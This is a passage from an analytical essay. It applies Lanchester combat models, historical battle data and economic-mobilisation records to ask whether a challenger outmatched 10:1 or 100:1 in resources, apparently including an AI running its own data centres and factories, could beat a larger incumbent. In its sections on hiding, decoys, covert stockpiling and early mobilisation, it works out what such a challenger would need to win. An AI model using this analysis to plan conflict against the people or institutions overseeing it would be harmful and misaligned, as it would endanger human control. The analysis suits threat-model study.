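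Choosing the best set of sites is NP-hard, which means nobody knows a method that stays fast on every large case. But Slavík and Švígler give an exact method for whole numbers of machines, which would take roughly a trillion steps for a thousand sites and a million machines. An AI with its own data centres could easily do that, so neither side is likely to gain much from better computation. However, the method requires knowing how many defenders are at every site, and one side could have much better information about that than the other.

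### Hiding

In 1962 S. J. Deitchman modelled a guerrilla force that can see its enemy while the enemy fires blindly back. Let the challenger be the hidden side, and suppose its machines could be in any of S equally likely places. An incumbent machine that fires at a random place hits something with probability x/S, so

dx/dt = −b y x / S
dy/dt = −a x

Dividing and integrating as before shows that b y²/(2S) − a x stays constant, so the challenger wins if a x is greater than b y²/(2S) at the start. The hidden challenger's strength grows in proportion to its numbers and the exposed incumbent's grows with the square of its numbers, but a larger S reduces the incumbent's strength. With equal weapons, the challenger needs more than R²/2 hiding places for each of its machines, which is 50 at 10:1 and 5,000 at 100:1. If both forces grow tenfold, the challenger needs ten times as many hiding places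 in total.

Decoys can also offset a disadvantage in numbers. MacKay shows that a mixed force under aimed fire has a strength equal to its average quality times the square of its total number. Adding nine harmless dummies to each real weapon divides average quality by 10 but multiplies the squared number by 100, so the force becomes ten times as strong. A challenger outnumbered 10:1, with weapons of equal quality, would need 99 dummies per weapon to match the incumbent. Those dummies would have to fool the incumbent until the end, and the incumbent could build dummies too.

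The incumbent's sensors may matter more than its weapons. Slavík and Švígler describe a model by Kaplan, Kress and Szechtman in which each shot at an insurgent force has some probability of targeting a real insurgent. If that probability is constant and the two sides' weapons are equal, a hidden challenger outnumbered 10:1 wins only if fewer than 1 percent of the incumbent's shots go to real targets, and the threshold falls to 0.01 percent at 100:1. Capturing one map of the challenger's positions could therefore end the war. MacKay also warns that if the enemy learns to aim, it may be able to divide a dispersed force, which must then regroup quickly.

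Hiding also helps survival much more than conquest, because the challenger has to come into the open to attack, while the incumbent's forces can hide. To win such an attack at 10:1, the challenger would need a multiplier above 200 even if the incumbent had no spare hiding places, because the challenger's fire grows less accurate as targets become scarce.

In some models of human insurgency, extra firepower can make the stronger side lose. *The planar Lanchester model of insurgent warfare* (Aghaieebeiklavasani and Rokni Lamouki, 2025) explains that this happens because harming civilians drives recruits to the insurgents. The same could happen in a war between AIs only if there were a population able to take sides.

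### Reinforcements

So far each side has fought with what it had on the first day. Now let the challenger's factories add p machines a day and the incumbent's add q, and let each machine on either side destroy c opponents a day:

dx/dt = p − c y
dy/dt = q − c x

Let D = (x + p/c) − (y + q/c). Subtracting the second equation from the first gives dD/dt = c D, so D grows exponentially and never changes sign. If D starts positive, the challenger wins. Its force cannot reach zero, because when x is close to zero, a positive D means that its factories build machines faster than the incumbent can destroy them. The side that starts with the larger sum of force and production/c therefore wins.

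The term p/c is a side's output during the time one machine takes to destroy one opponent. If that takes a day, p/c is one day's output and the stocks decide the war. If it takes a year, each side can count a year of production as part of its army.

When the incumbent leads 10:1 in both weapons and production, the challenger still needs a multiplier of 100. It does better if the incumbent has more factories but fewer weapons. Suppose the challenger has 500 weapons and makes 100 a year, while the incumbent has 50 and makes 1,000. The challenger wins if each weapon destroys more than two enemy weapons a year. If the incumbent makes 10,000 a year, that threshold rises to 22. To build its arsenal, the challenger must have stockpiled five years of output without prompting the incumbent to do the same.

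Replacements can matter within weeks. According to the daily figures in Das (2019), *Modeling Competitive Dynamics with Heterogeneous Lanchester Equations*, German forces at Kursk began with about 1,180 tanks, lost 1,229 in fourteen days, and still had 588 at the end. Repairs and new arrivals must have supplied more than 600. The equations assume that this flow is constant and that nobody bombs its source. A war between industrial bases would break both assumptions.

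### Missile salvos

Fleets armed with missiles don't wear each other down gradually. They exchange a few large salvos, and in 1995 the American naval analyst Wayne Hughes published a model for such exchanges. Suppose each challenger ship fires n accurate missiles, and each incumbent ship can shoot down d missiles and sinks after s hits. One salvo then sinks

(n x − d y) / s

incumbent ships, with a minimum of zero and a maximum of the whole fleet.

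Suppose each ship can shoot down one missile (d = 1) and sinks after two hits (s = 2). At 10:1, the incumbent shoots down ten missiles for every challenger ship, so a challenger that fires ten missiles per ship scores no hits, while one that fires thirty sinks the entire fleet. At 100:1, those thresholds rise to 100 and 300. The requirement grows in proportion to R, even though the missiles are aimed, because a fleet sunk by the first salvo can't fire back.

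That holds only for a surprise attack that finds every ship. If both sides fire at once and the incumbent's ships also carry thirty missiles each, each challenger ship faces 300 missiles and stops one. Scouting and shooting first are therefore very valuable in Hughes's model. Whether a side can afford thirty missiles per ship depends on the price of missiles relative to interceptors and ships.

### Tests on real battles

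The Dupuy Institute's *The Lanchester Equations and Historical Warfare* (2018) observed that theorists have produced variants of these equations much faster than anybody has tested them. Tests need daily strengths and losses for both sides, and few battles have such records.

J. H. Engel made the first such test in 1954, using the American invasion of Iwo Jima in 1945. About 54,000 American troops landed at first and 19,000 more arrived within a week, against 21,500 Japanese. Engel had daily figures only for the Americans. For the Japanese, he knew the initial number and assumed that nobody was left at the end. He judged by eye that the square law fitted well. Samz revised the figures in *Some Comments on Engel's "A Verification of Lanchester's Law"* (1972) and still found a close fit.

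Stymfal (2022), in *Revisiting Engel's Verification of Lanchester's Square Law*, repeated the exercise by simulating more than three billion versions of the battle and measuring fit with R², where 1 is perfect. The best square law scored 0.994, but the linear law scored 0.90, and many laws in between also fit well, some scoring above 0.99. The number of American troops still fighting changes smoothly apart from known reinforcements, so many curves can fit it. Without daily figures for Japanese troops, nothing constrains their half of the model.

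Lanchester's laws fitted worse when researchers had better data. Jerome Bracken used ten days of data from the 1944 German offensive in the Ardennes and found that the linear law fitted best. Ronald Fricker added air sorties and concluded that an army's losses depended more on its own size than on the enemy's. For Kursk, historians have daily figures for both sides. *Exploring the Validation of Lanchester Equations for the Battle of Kursk* (Dinges, 2001) counted only the units that were fighting each day, and got an R² of 0.62 for the linear law and 0.29 for the square law. *Fitting Lanchester Equations to the Battles of Kursk and Ardennes* (Lucas and Turkes, 2004) found that many different exponents fitted about equally well and that none fitted well, which explains why earlier researchers had drawn opposite conclusions from the same data.

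One reason for the failures is that the coefficients a and b do not stay constant. *Validating Lanchester's square law and other attrition models* (Hartley and Helmbold, 1995) found that the Inchon–Seoul campaign of the Korean War looked more like three battles than one. Das improved the fit for Kursk by dividing the battle into phases and separating tanks from artillery. His version with new coefficients every day fits perfectly, but it uses about a hundred parameters to match 28 daily loss figures. His five-phase version predicted days left out of the fit almost as well. MacKay suggests another reason is that well-recorded battles tend to be strings of small engagements, whereas the square law assumes one continuous fight.

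*The Least Action-Augmented Lanchester Model* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) predicts each day's strength from earlier days, which is a harder test than fitting. At Kursk the square law did worse than guessing the average daily loss, for both armies and every fitting window tested. The paper's alternative, which borrows the principle of least action from physics, did much better for the Germans (an R² of 0.98) than for the Soviets (0.24 to 0.37). In its simplest form, however, it amounts to predicting that an army will lose the same fraction of its strength tomorrow as today. That prediction does not use the enemy's numbers, so it cannot be used to estimate how much better a smaller force must fight.

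Evidence from several centuries of battles also counts against the square law. Lanchester expected it to replace the linear law as firearms improved, but the Dupuy Institute found that the relationship between force ratios and loss ratios hardly differed between 1600–1900 and 1904–1991. It also found no support for the old rule that attackers need three-to-one odds. MacKay reports that Dean Hartley's analysis of many battles found a best exponent on numbers of 0.7, lower than in either law. With that exponent, the challenger would break even with a multiplier of 5 at 10:1 and 25 at 100:1. But Hartley's exponent describes how losses varied among armies that mostly had comparable strength, so it is weak evidence for multipliers this low.

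The table uses the same records to estimate how large a quality advantage real armies have had. The estimate for the Japanese on Iwo Jima uses Stymfal's coefficients, and the one for German tanks at Kursk is a rough calculation from the losses and average strengths in Das's data.

| Smaller force | Law | Multiplier it had | Multiplier it needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japanese, Iwo Jima | Square | 5 | 6 to 12 |
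| Japanese, Iwo Jima | Linear | 1 | 2.5 to 3.4 |
| German tanks, Kursk | Square | 4.4 | 5.7 |
| German tanks, Kursk | Linear | 1.9 | 2.4 |

The range for Iwo Jima depends on whether one counts the later American reinforcements. The Kursk figures probably overstate the quality of the German tanks, since mines and guns also destroyed Soviet tanks. The choice of law changes both the estimated quality multiplier and the multiplier required, so an estimate made under one law is not comparable with a threshold from the other. Under both laws, two experienced armies fell short of the required multiplier at odds of no more than 3.4:1. A challenger outnumbered 10:1 would need a multiplier about twenty times as large as either army's under the square law, or five to ten times as large under the linear law.

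## How far has economic size decided past wars?

The flow of new weapons matters more the longer the fighting lasts, so resource ratios might predict the winners of wars better than the winners of battles. The evidence comes from statistics on hundreds of international disputes and from the economic records of the two world wars.

### Which measure of size predicts the winner?

Defence budgets, numbers of soldiers and stocks of equipment predicted the winners of battles no better than a coin toss, according to research summarised in The Wilson Quarterly (2010). The political scientist Michael Beckley tested other measures on 381 battles since 1900 and found that the best single predictor was a country's income per head.

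Political scientists usually measure power by GDP or by the Composite Index of National Capability, which averages a country's shares of the world's population, heavy industry and military strength. In *The Power of Nations*, a 2018 article in *International Security*, Michael Beckley argued that both measures overrate large, poor countries, whose people consume most of what they produce. He multiplied GDP by GDP per head to get a rough measure of what a country has left over. He found that this predicted the results of great powers' wars and disputes over two centuries better than measures of total resources did.

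Mark Harrison's *The economics of World War II* (1998) puts China's 1938 GDP at 1.4 times that of Japan and its colonies, but its income per head at less than half as high. On Beckley's measure, which multiplies GDP by GDP per head, Japan's empire was 1.6 times as strong as China. That fits Japan's conquests there after 1937 much better than GDP alone does. The measure does worse for Germany and the Soviet Union. Their economies were about equal in size, but Germans were more than twice as rich, so on this measure Germany was 2.3 times as strong. The Soviet Union won, though it had powerful allies.

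*Deficiency of Disparity* argues that GDP and the composite index predict particular wars poorly, because doctrine, readiness and the ability to send forces abroad also matter.

### What a windfall does

Rich countries may also win wars because of what made them rich, such as competent government. *Who Wins Wars?* (Federle, Rohner and Schularick, 2025) tried to isolate the effect of money by using world commodity prices, which usually change for reasons unrelated to a particular dispute. If oil prices rise during a dispute between Venezuela and Chile, Venezuela gains because it exports oil, and Chile loses because it imports it.

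For each commodity, they multiplied the price change since the year before the dispute by the country's net exports in that year. They added the results over all commodities and all years of the dispute, divided the total by GDP, and subtracted the opponent's figure. They compared this relative windfall with the outcome, which they scored as a defeat, a draw or a victory. Their data cover 742 disputes between pairs of countries from 1977 to 2013.

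A windfall worth 10 percent of GDP raised a country's chance of finishing one step higher (a draw instead of a defeat, or a victory instead of a draw) by 3.2 percentage points. Only about a tenth of a windfall reached the military budget during a conflict. Together, these estimates suggest that raising military spending by 10 percent of GDP would improve the chance by about 32 percentage points.

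The 3.2-point estimate held up well to their checks. When they shuffled the windfalls at random among the disputes, only one shuffle in a thousand produced an effect as large. A war might also change the prices of the two countries' exports, so they tried leaving out goods in which the pair had a large share of world trade. This gave estimates between 3.1 and 5.0 points, depending on the cutoff for a large share.

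The 32-point figure is much less certain. It assumes that a windfall helps only by raising military spending, although a government could also use the money to keep its allies or feed its cities. The estimate that a tenth of the money reaches the military is also imprecise. The two ends of its 95 percent confidence interval give effects of 19 points and an impossible 270 points.

Schularick's claim in the Kiel Institute's *Historical Data Shows* that "countries win wars because of their financial resources" rests mostly on disputes that fell short of full war. The institute's summary refers to 700 wars, but only 1.4 percent of the disputes, or about ten, killed the 1,000 soldiers that the data require for a full war. Another 58 percent involved some use of force, such as a clash or a blockade, and in the rest the two sides only threatened or displayed force. The estimated effect was 3.9 points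 among disputes that reached the use of force, compared with 3.2 overall. Money may matter more as fighting becomes more serious, but the difference is within the margin of error.

The paper's main example is two wars between Libya and Chad. When oil prices surged around 1980, Libya's windfall exceeded a year of its GDP, and it won the first war. It lost the second, in 1986 and 1987, after Saudi Arabia had driven the oil price down and Libya could no longer pay cash for Soviet weapons. Chad also had help from France and other Western countries.

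The method gives little direct evidence about a 10:1 ratio, because it compares each pair of countries with itself at different times, so any constant advantage drops out. Without that restriction, the model explained about 2 percent of the variation in outcomes whether or not it included the two sides' relative GDP and population. Economic size seems a poor guide to who backs down in a border incident, perhaps because the larger country often cares less about the result.

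We can still convert the 32-point estimate into a decisiveness exponent, m. Countries in conflict spent about 5 percent of GDP on their militaries on average, so spending an extra 10 percent of GDP triples the budget. If a draw counts as half a win, a 32-point higher chance of moving up one step adds 16 points to the chance of winning. Raising that chance from 50 to 66 percent by tripling spending implies an m of about 0.6, close to the 0.70 that Hwang estimated from older European battles. With an m of 0.6, a challenger would win 20 percent of the time against an opponent with 10 times its resources, and 6 percent of the time against one with 100 times its resources. These odds are probably too generous to the challenger, because we are applying an estimate from typical disputes, in which most of the larger country's economy stays out of the fight, to a war for survival.

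### The coalitions of the two world wars

The world wars show what economic size can do when countries use it, because the largest economies devoted about half their output to fighting. In November 1914 the Allies had 2.9 times the GDP of the Central Powers, which were Germany, Austria-Hungary and the Ottoman Empire. By November 1918, after the United States had joined the Allies and Russia had left, the ratio had risen to 4.6.

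The historian Niall Ferguson concluded that the Allies should have won quickly with this advantage. Broadberry, in *The economic factors that shaped the First World War*, replies that they could not use much of their output for war because it came from poor countries. He treats a country's level of development as multiplying the effect of its size. Harrison (2004), in *Why the Rich Won*, illustrates this with the British Empire. Britain's colonies, leaving out richer dominions such as Canada, had eight times Britain's population but about the same total income as Britain. Most of that income kept the colonies' own people alive, and their governments had little ability to tax the rest. Counting only the great powers, the Allies had 1.8 times their opponents' GDP in 1914 and 2.5 times in 1918.

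Broadberry traces the effect of poverty to farming. British farmers responded to higher prices by ploughing unused land, while the German army took men and horses away from the farms. German factories also stopped making the household goods that peasants bought, so peasants had less reason to sell food. In all three Central Powers, and in Russia, food became scarce well before weapons and ammunition did. Many observers had instead expected Germany, with its many small farms, to feed itself and Britain to starve without imported food.

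Even without people to feed, an industrial base must use part of its output for upkeep, repairing and replacing its own machines. Suppose upkeep takes half of the incumbent's output and four fifths of the challenger's. A 10:1 ratio in output then becomes a 25:1 ratio in surplus, the output left after upkeep, and 100:1 becomes 250:1. If the challenger has newer machines and upkeep takes only a fifth of its output, the ratios in surplus fall to about 6:1 and 63:1.

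The table shows Harrison's figures for the Second World War. The first two rows compare GDP, and the others give military spending as a share of national income. He counts the United States and the Soviet Union as Allies in every year, even before they entered the war.

| | 1939 | 1940 | 1941 | 1942 | 1943 | 1944 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allied GDP ÷ Axis GDP | 2.3 | 2.1 | 2.0 | 2.1 | 2.3 | 3.1 |
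| Soviet GDP ÷ German GDP | 1.0 | 1.1 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| United States | 1% | 2% | 11% | 31% | 42% | 42% |
| Britain | 15% | 44% | 53% | 52% | 55% | 53% |
| Soviet Union | no figure | 17% | 28% | 61% | 61% | 53% |
| Germany | 23% | 40% | 52% | 64% | 70% | about 75% |
| Italy | 8% | 12% | 23% | 22% | 21% | no figure |
| Japan | 22% | 22% | 27% | 33% | 43% | 76% |

From 1942 to 1944 the Allies had about 2.5 times the GDP of the Axis, and their lead in major weapons was at least as large:

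| Output, 1942–44 (thousands) | Tanks and self-propelled guns | Combat aircraft | Guns |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 86 | 153 | 512 |
| Britain | 21 | 62 | 317 |
| Soviet Union | 78 | 85 | 380 |
| Germany | 35 | 65 | 262 |
| Japan | 2 | 41 | 126 |
| Italy | 2 | 9 | 7 |
| Allied output ÷ Axis output | 4.7 | 2.6 | 3.1 |

Harrison argues that economic size decided the Second World War only after the Axis had failed to win quickly. Until early 1942, Germany and Japan made huge conquests against a richer coalition through surprise, speed and better-led armies. He thinks their soldiers would have kept winning on equal terms, and the western Allies needed about a three-to-one advantage to beat them. By this account, the German and Japanese armies' advantage in quality was worth less than a factor of about three, far below the factor of 10 that the challenger needs even under the simplest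 accounting.

He also thinks that advantages in leadership, organisation and morale tend to shrink during a long war, because losing armies learn from their defeats. The same happens with weapons. The Germans met superior Soviet tanks in 1941, and by 1943 they had built better ones, which Soviet designers then had to match. A challenger that relies on better weapons would have to either win before the incumbent copied them or keep inventing faster than the incumbent.

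The larger coalition won both world wars, but two wars are weak evidence about how strongly size matters. At a GDP ratio of 2.5, the larger side would win both wars 43 percent of the time if the exponent m were 0.70, and 92 percent of the time if m were 3.42, Hwang's estimate from Second World War battles. These results favour the higher exponent by only about two to one. The GDP ratio between the coalitions was never close to 10:1. Even in 1945, when the German and Japanese economies were collapsing, it reached only 5.0.

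The Axis could improve its resource ratio through conquest. The countries it had gained by 1942, through invasion or alliance, had produced slightly more before the war than the original Axis countries and their colonies. Germany extracted 30 to 40 percent of the output of France, the Netherlands and Norway, but much less from the poorer lands to the east, and French output fell from year to year under occupation. If a challenger outproduced 10:1 captured industry as large as its own from its opponent and extracted 35 percent of the output, the ratio would fall to 6.7:1. The same conquest would reduce a 100:1 ratio to 73:1.

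Fighting on the incumbent's territory would also reduce its output. Federle, Meier and colleagues (2026) found in *The Price of War* that a war of average intensity cuts output by close to 10 percent in the country where it is fought. Losses on that scale would only reduce a 10:1 output ratio to 9:1, so the challenger would have to do far more damage than wars usually cause to close the gap.

### How quickly the United States converted

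Before the war, the United States had the world's largest economy but made few weapons. It spent 1 percent of its national income on its military in 1939, 11 percent in 1941 and 42 percent in 1943. Multiplying each year's share by GDP suggests that military spending rose about thirtyfold between 1940 and 1943.

American factories raised output quickly after the United States entered the Second World War in December 1941. That month they made 1,400 combat aircraft and 900 tanks and self-propelled guns. By 1943 they were making 3,200 tanks and self-propelled guns a month, and by 1944, 6,200 aircraft a month.

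American output of combat aircraft tripled between 1942 and 1944 while GDP rose by about a fifth, so most of the increase came from shifting resources to war production rather than from economic growth. CEPR's *The Economics of the Second World War* puts real GDP growth from 1940 to 1945 at 72 percent, while Harrison's figures imply 56 percent. At these rates, the economy would have taken six to eight years to double.

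The United States also entered World War II with many factories and workers idle from the Depression, which made it easier to produce more weapons without cutting civilian consumption. An AI incumbent that already runs its factories at full capacity would have to give up something else to make more weapons, such as building new factories. But it would not need to persuade voters or retrain millions of workers, and it might have designed its factories to switch between products.

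### How the Soviet Union out-produced Germany

By 1942 Germany had occupied Soviet territory where more than a third of the country's prewar population had lived. Soviet GDP had fallen by a third since 1940. The Soviet Union nevertheless made far more of the main weapons of land warfare than Germany did that year, with a smaller economy and about the same share of income spent on war:

| 1942 | Soviet Union | Germany |
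|---|---|---|
| GDP (billions of 1990 dollars) | 274 | 417 |
| Share of income spent on war | 61% | 63% |
| Tanks and self-propelled guns | 24,400 | 6,200 |
| Combat aircraft | 21,700 | 11,600 |
| Guns | 127,000 | 41,000 |
| Mortars | 230,000 | 9,800 |

For each dollar of military spending, the Soviet Union made about three times as many aircraft as Germany, five times as many guns and six times as many tanks.

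Harrison attributes much of this to mass production. Soviet factories made a few standard designs with interchangeable parts on assembly lines, while German firms relied on skilled craftsmen who kept improving their products. The Soviet Union had also begun to rearm before the war, and it moved 44 percent of its national output from civilian to military use in two years, the fastest shift of any great power. Earlier large, poor economies had collapsed under heavy attack. The Soviet economy held together partly because the state could force farmers to deliver food to the towns. American and British aid also helped.

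The comparison overstates the Soviet advantage in efficiency. Germany also launched 244 submarines in 1942, while the Soviet Union spent little on its navy or on long-range bombers. Counting tanks also leaves out differences in their size and quality. Harrison still considers the Soviet Union an exception to the rule that richer countries mobilise better, and credits Stalin's command economy with producing military power out of proportion to the economy's size.

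The Soviet lead in production didn't last. Germany began to adopt mass production in 1942, and by 1944 it made slightly more combat aircraft than the Soviet Union and about a fifth more guns, despite Allied bombing. Germany's aircraft output had tripled in two years while its GDP grew by 5 percent.

If a challenger could make three to six times as many weapons per unit of resources as the incumbent, a 10:1 disadvantage in resources would shrink to between 1.7:1 and 3.3:1 in weapons. A 100:1 disadvantage would still leave it outnumbered by 17:1 to 33:1. A challenger could expect so large an advantage in efficiency only if the incumbent organised its factories badly, and Germany needed about two years to correct that mistake.

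### Mobilising before the incumbent does

The Pacific war came closest to a 10:1 contest between great powers. American GDP was about five times Japan's in 1940 and almost eight times as large by 1944. But in 1940 Japan spent roughly twice as much on its military as the United States, because it devoted 22 percent of its income to the military and the United States 2 percent. By 1943 the United States was spending about seven times as much as Japan, though some of that went to fighting Germany.

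Japan then raised its military share to 76 percent in 1944. The ratio of the two sides' military spending narrowed to about 4.4:1, but the Japanese economy collapsed the following year because the Allied blockade had cut off the imports of fuel and raw materials that its factories needed. Harrison concludes that Italy's and Japan's mobilisation rates hardly mattered to the outcome, since their economies were so much smaller than the combined economies of Britain and the United States.

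The next table shows the two running cases if the challenger spends 70 percent of its output on war throughout, as Germany did in 1943, and the incumbent mobilises on the timetable the United States followed from 1939.

| Incumbent's share of output spent on war | Military spending at 10:1 | Military spending at 100:1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% (as in 1939) | challenger leads 7:1 | incumbent leads 1.4:1 |
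| 2% (1940) | challenger leads 3.5:1 | incumbent leads 2.9:1 |
| 11% (1941) | incumbent leads 1.6:1 | incumbent leads 16:1 |
| 31% (1942) | incumbent leads 4.4:1 | incumbent leads 44:1 |
| 42% (1943) | incumbent leads 6:1 | incumbent leads 60:1 |

At 10:1, a fully mobilised challenger could out-produce an unprepared incumbent for a year or two. It would then have a large stock of weapons but a small flow of new ones, which favours an early attack. At 100:1 it would never have this chance, because the incumbent could match its weapons production by spending 0.7 percent of its own output. Even at 10:1 the incumbent needs to spend only 7 percent, less than Italy spent in 1939.

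## How have materially weaker sides won or survived?

Coalitions with two or three times their opponents' output won both world wars, but many weaker countries have survived against opponents with much larger advantages. In 1965 the United States had ten times the population and armed forces of North Vietnam, and eight years later it withdrew without winning.

### How often the weaker side wins

The best-known count is in *How the Weak Win Wars* (Arreguín-Toft 2001). The paper measures a country's power as its population multiplied by the size of its armed forces, and calls a war asymmetric if one side has at least ten times the other's power. Multiplying the two makes the gap look bigger than it would on the scale of R. A country with 3.2 times the people and 3.2 times the soldiers already scores 10:1, and a challenger at R = 10 would score 100:1, about what North Vietnam faced.

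Arreguín-Toft's later book, also called *How the Weak Win Wars*, covers 200 such wars between 1800 and 2003. The weaker side won 28.5 percent of them, and its share rose steadily:

| Period | Wars the weaker side won | Wars with mismatched strategies |
|---|---|---|
| 1800–1849 | 11.8% | 5.9% |
| 1850–1899 | 20.5% | 10.1% |
| 1900–1949 | 34.9% | 16.1% |
| 1950–1999 | 51.2% | 22.2% |

The last column comes from the earlier article, which covers slightly fewer wars. In it, he counted stalemates and unfinished wars as losses for the stronger side, so "won" is closer to "avoided defeat", which is all a challenger trying to survive needs.

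In the ratio form of the contest success function, these results imply a decisiveness exponent of 0.8 for a side that is outmatched 3.2:1 and wins 28.5 percent of the time. The same calculation gives about 1.7 for 1800–1849 and roughly zero for 1950–1999, which would mean that size no longer mattered. War is unlikely to have changed that much, and it is more likely that the larger countries used less of what they had after 1950.

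Arreguín-Toft explains weaker sides' victories by how the two sides' strategies interact. A direct approach tries to destroy the enemy's armed forces. An indirect approach targets the enemy's will to continue, which for the weaker side means guerrilla warfare and for the stronger side means what he calls barbarism, such as systematic attacks on civilians. The stronger side won 76 percent of the wars in which both sides took the same kind of approach, but the weaker side won 63 percent of those in which the approaches differed. Wars with differing approaches also lasted longer, 4.9 years on average against 2.7. He thinks this delay hurts the stronger side, because governments that promised a quick victory over a small enemy lose support when it doesn't come.

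The weaker side won 63 percent of the wars with mismatched strategies and 24 percent of the others. This difference is statistically strong, but it leaves most of the weaker side's victories unexplained. Only about 22 of the roughly 170 wars in the article were mismatched, so around 35 of the weaker side's 49 victories came in wars where both sides took the same approach. The share of wars that were mismatched rose by 16 percentage points over the two centuries. Given the 39-point gap in win rates, that accounts for about 6 points of the 39-point rise in the weaker side's overall win rate.

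Some of the effect may also come from how he classified the wars. He counted a bombing campaign that killed civilians as barbarism if it continued after damage assessments had cast serious doubt on whether it was working. He was therefore less likely to count a campaign that worked, which makes barbarism against a conventional defence look less effective than it is.

Guerrillas need somewhere to hide and people willing to help them, and a determined enemy can remove both. From 1830 to 1859 the Russian Empire fought the Murids, Muslim highlanders who attacked Russian columns and then hid in the beech forests of Chechnya. After cutting down the forests, the Russians could bring up heavy artillery against the mountain strongholds, and resistance soon collapsed.

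Foreign support may also help explain the trend, because the two superpowers armed each other's enemies during the Cold War. Arreguín-Toft found that even without such support, the weaker side was three times as likely to win when the two sides' strategies were mismatched than when they matched. This supports his claim about strategy but doesn't measure how much foreign support helped. He also left out the few wars in which the balance of forces moved sharply toward equality, which may include some where outside help mattered most.

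### Wars that matter less to one side

Mack (1975) offers an older explanation in *Why Big Nations Lose Small Wars*. In the colonial wars he studied, the insurgents could not invade the great power they were fighting. They stood to lose everything, while the great power stood to lose a distant possession. The war was therefore total for the insurgents but limited for the great power, where it competed with everything else people wanted from the government. Mack notes that at their peak, American forces in Vietnam were less than a quarter of one percent of the American population.

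On this account the stronger side loses politically, often while winning the battles. France destroyed the Algerian rebels' network in the Battle of Algiers and left Algeria within four years. At Dien Bien Phu in 1954 it lost only 3 percent of its troops in Indochina, but the shock left the government unable to send more. After the Tet offensive of 1968, a military defeat for the Vietnamese communists, Washington for the first time refused its generals' request for reinforcements. The stronger side also faces a military dilemma, which Mack takes from Mao Zedong. If it spreads its troops out to hold territory, each post is weak enough to attack, but if it concentrates them, it leaves most of the country to the guerrillas.

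Mack's argument does not require the stronger side to be a democracy. He concedes that the Soviet Union crushed Hungary in 1956 and Czechoslovakia in 1968 without trouble at home. But Portugal, a dictatorship, was fighting in three African colonies as he wrote, and its ruling elite was split over whether the colonies or closer ties with Europe were worth more. Soon after he finished the article, a coup ended both the dictatorship and the wars.

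Arreguín-Toft objects that power does not reliably predict how much a country cares. Britain fought two tiny Boer republics because it had convinced itself that losing the Cape would endanger India, and therefore the empire. He adds that if a large gap in power always produced a gap in commitment, the weaker side's success rate should have stayed constant. Both are fair objections to Mack's claim that strength leads to indifference, but neither refutes the simpler claim that a half-hearted country can lose to a committed one.

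We can measure half-heartedness by comparing what each side had with what it used. The United States had about 500,000 troops in Vietnam at the peak, roughly twice North Vietnam's entire armed forces in 1965, so the 10:1 ratio shrank to about 2:1 on the ground. This count leaves out the South Vietnamese army on one side and the southern guerrillas on the other.

Even at 2:1, North Vietnam needed more than American impatience to win. In the large battles from 1965 on, American firepower destroyed the North's regular units so reliably that the North shifted resources into the guerrilla war, where its fighters could hide. The Soviet Union and China kept supplying weapons, many of them sent along the Ho Chi Minh Trail through Laos and Cambodia. The United States had also ruled out overthrowing the northern government, partly for fear that China would intervene, so the North could keep losing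 battles in the South without risking its own existence. It conquered the South in 1975 with tanks and regular divisions, two years after the last American combat troops had left.

### Ukraine

Ukraine has held out since February 2022 against an economy about twelve times the size of its own. In 2025, Russia spent $190 billion on its military, or 7.5 percent of its GDP, while Ukraine spent $84.1 billion, or about 40 percent of its GDP, according to Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) figures in Euromaidan Press' *Russia’s military spending hits $190 billion in 2025*. Because Ukraine committed a much larger share of its GDP, Russia's advantage in military spending was only 2.3:1. The International Institute for Strategic Studies puts Ukraine's share at only 21 percent, according to Defense News' *Russia's defense spending surge tapers off in 2025, analysts find* (2026),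 which would make the spending ratio about 4:1.

Ukraine could not have kept this up alone. The United States allocated $127 billion to support it from 2022 to 2024, equal to about 60 percent of Ukraine's 2025 GDP, and nothing in 2025, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *Ukraine ranks seventh in world for military spending* (2026). Ukraine's budget for 2026 planned $113.8 billion in spending, including $66.3 billion for defence and security, and $68.7 billion in revenue, according to *Ukraine* (2025) by the Polish think tank OSW. Defence and security would therefore use almost all of Ukraine's own revenue, and foreign lenders and donors cover most of the remaining spending.

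The front has barely moved for years. *俄控制乌克兰领土降至20%* (凤凰网, 2026), a report from the Chinese-language broadcaster Phoenix based on American think tanks' maps, puts Russia's share of Ukraine at 27 percent within a month of the invasion, 17 to 18 percent a year later, and 19 to 20 percent in November 2026. Russia's net gain since February 2023 is about 16,000 square kilometres, or under 3 percent of the country. On 5 December 2026, the newsletter *The Ground War Slowed. It Did Not Turn* (Jomini of the West, 2026) reported that Russia had lost more ground than it took for a sixth week running, and put the probability that Russia's autumn offensive in the Donbas had run out of force at 80 to 95 percent. *Russlands Blutwalze dreht sich an Ort und Stelle* (Toggweiler and Schutter, 2026) reports that Russia's monthly death toll had meanwhile reached a record.

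Better weapons have helped Ukraine. The Swedish Institute of International Affairs' *Where does Ukraine stand after four years of full-scale war* projects that Ukraine will build more than 7 million drones in 2026, though the country remains short of air defences to protect its power grid. But Russia has never devoted as much of its income to this war as the Soviet Union did to its war against Germany, when the share reached 61 percent. Cooper's *A Budget for a Fifth Year of War* (2026) found that real growth in Russian military spending fell from 38 percent in 2024 to 6.1 percent in 2025, as the government tried to control inflation. Henry Boyd of the London institute told Defense News that a wider mobilisation remained Russia's last resort. If Russia spent the same share of GDP as Ukraine, the spending ratio would return to 12:1, and nobody knows whether Ukraine could survive that.

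### Borrowed strength

In the 1980s Chad was one of the world's poorest countries, and Libya's output was perhaps twenty times as large, though Chad had somewhat more people. Libya had occupied the Aouzou Strip, a band of desert in the far north of Chad, in 1973. By 1987 low oil prices had left Libya short of cash, but it still had far more tanks and aircraft. Chadian soldiers mounted French anti-tank missiles on Toyota pickup trucks, drove fast across desert they knew well, and struck Libyan columns from several sides. At Fada in January 1987 they destroyed about ninety tanks and lost about twenty men. French jets guarded the south, and the Chadian rebels who had fought for Libya changed sides. The two countries agreed to a ceasefire that September, and the International Court of Justice rejected Libya's claim to the strip in 1994.

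The two sides had roughly equal numbers of troops in northern Chad, and Libya was not fighting for its survival. Federle and colleagues attribute the outcome to money, which does help explain why Libya could not rebuild its army. But its soldiers had already been losing despite having better equipment, so skill and foreign missiles must have mattered at least as much.

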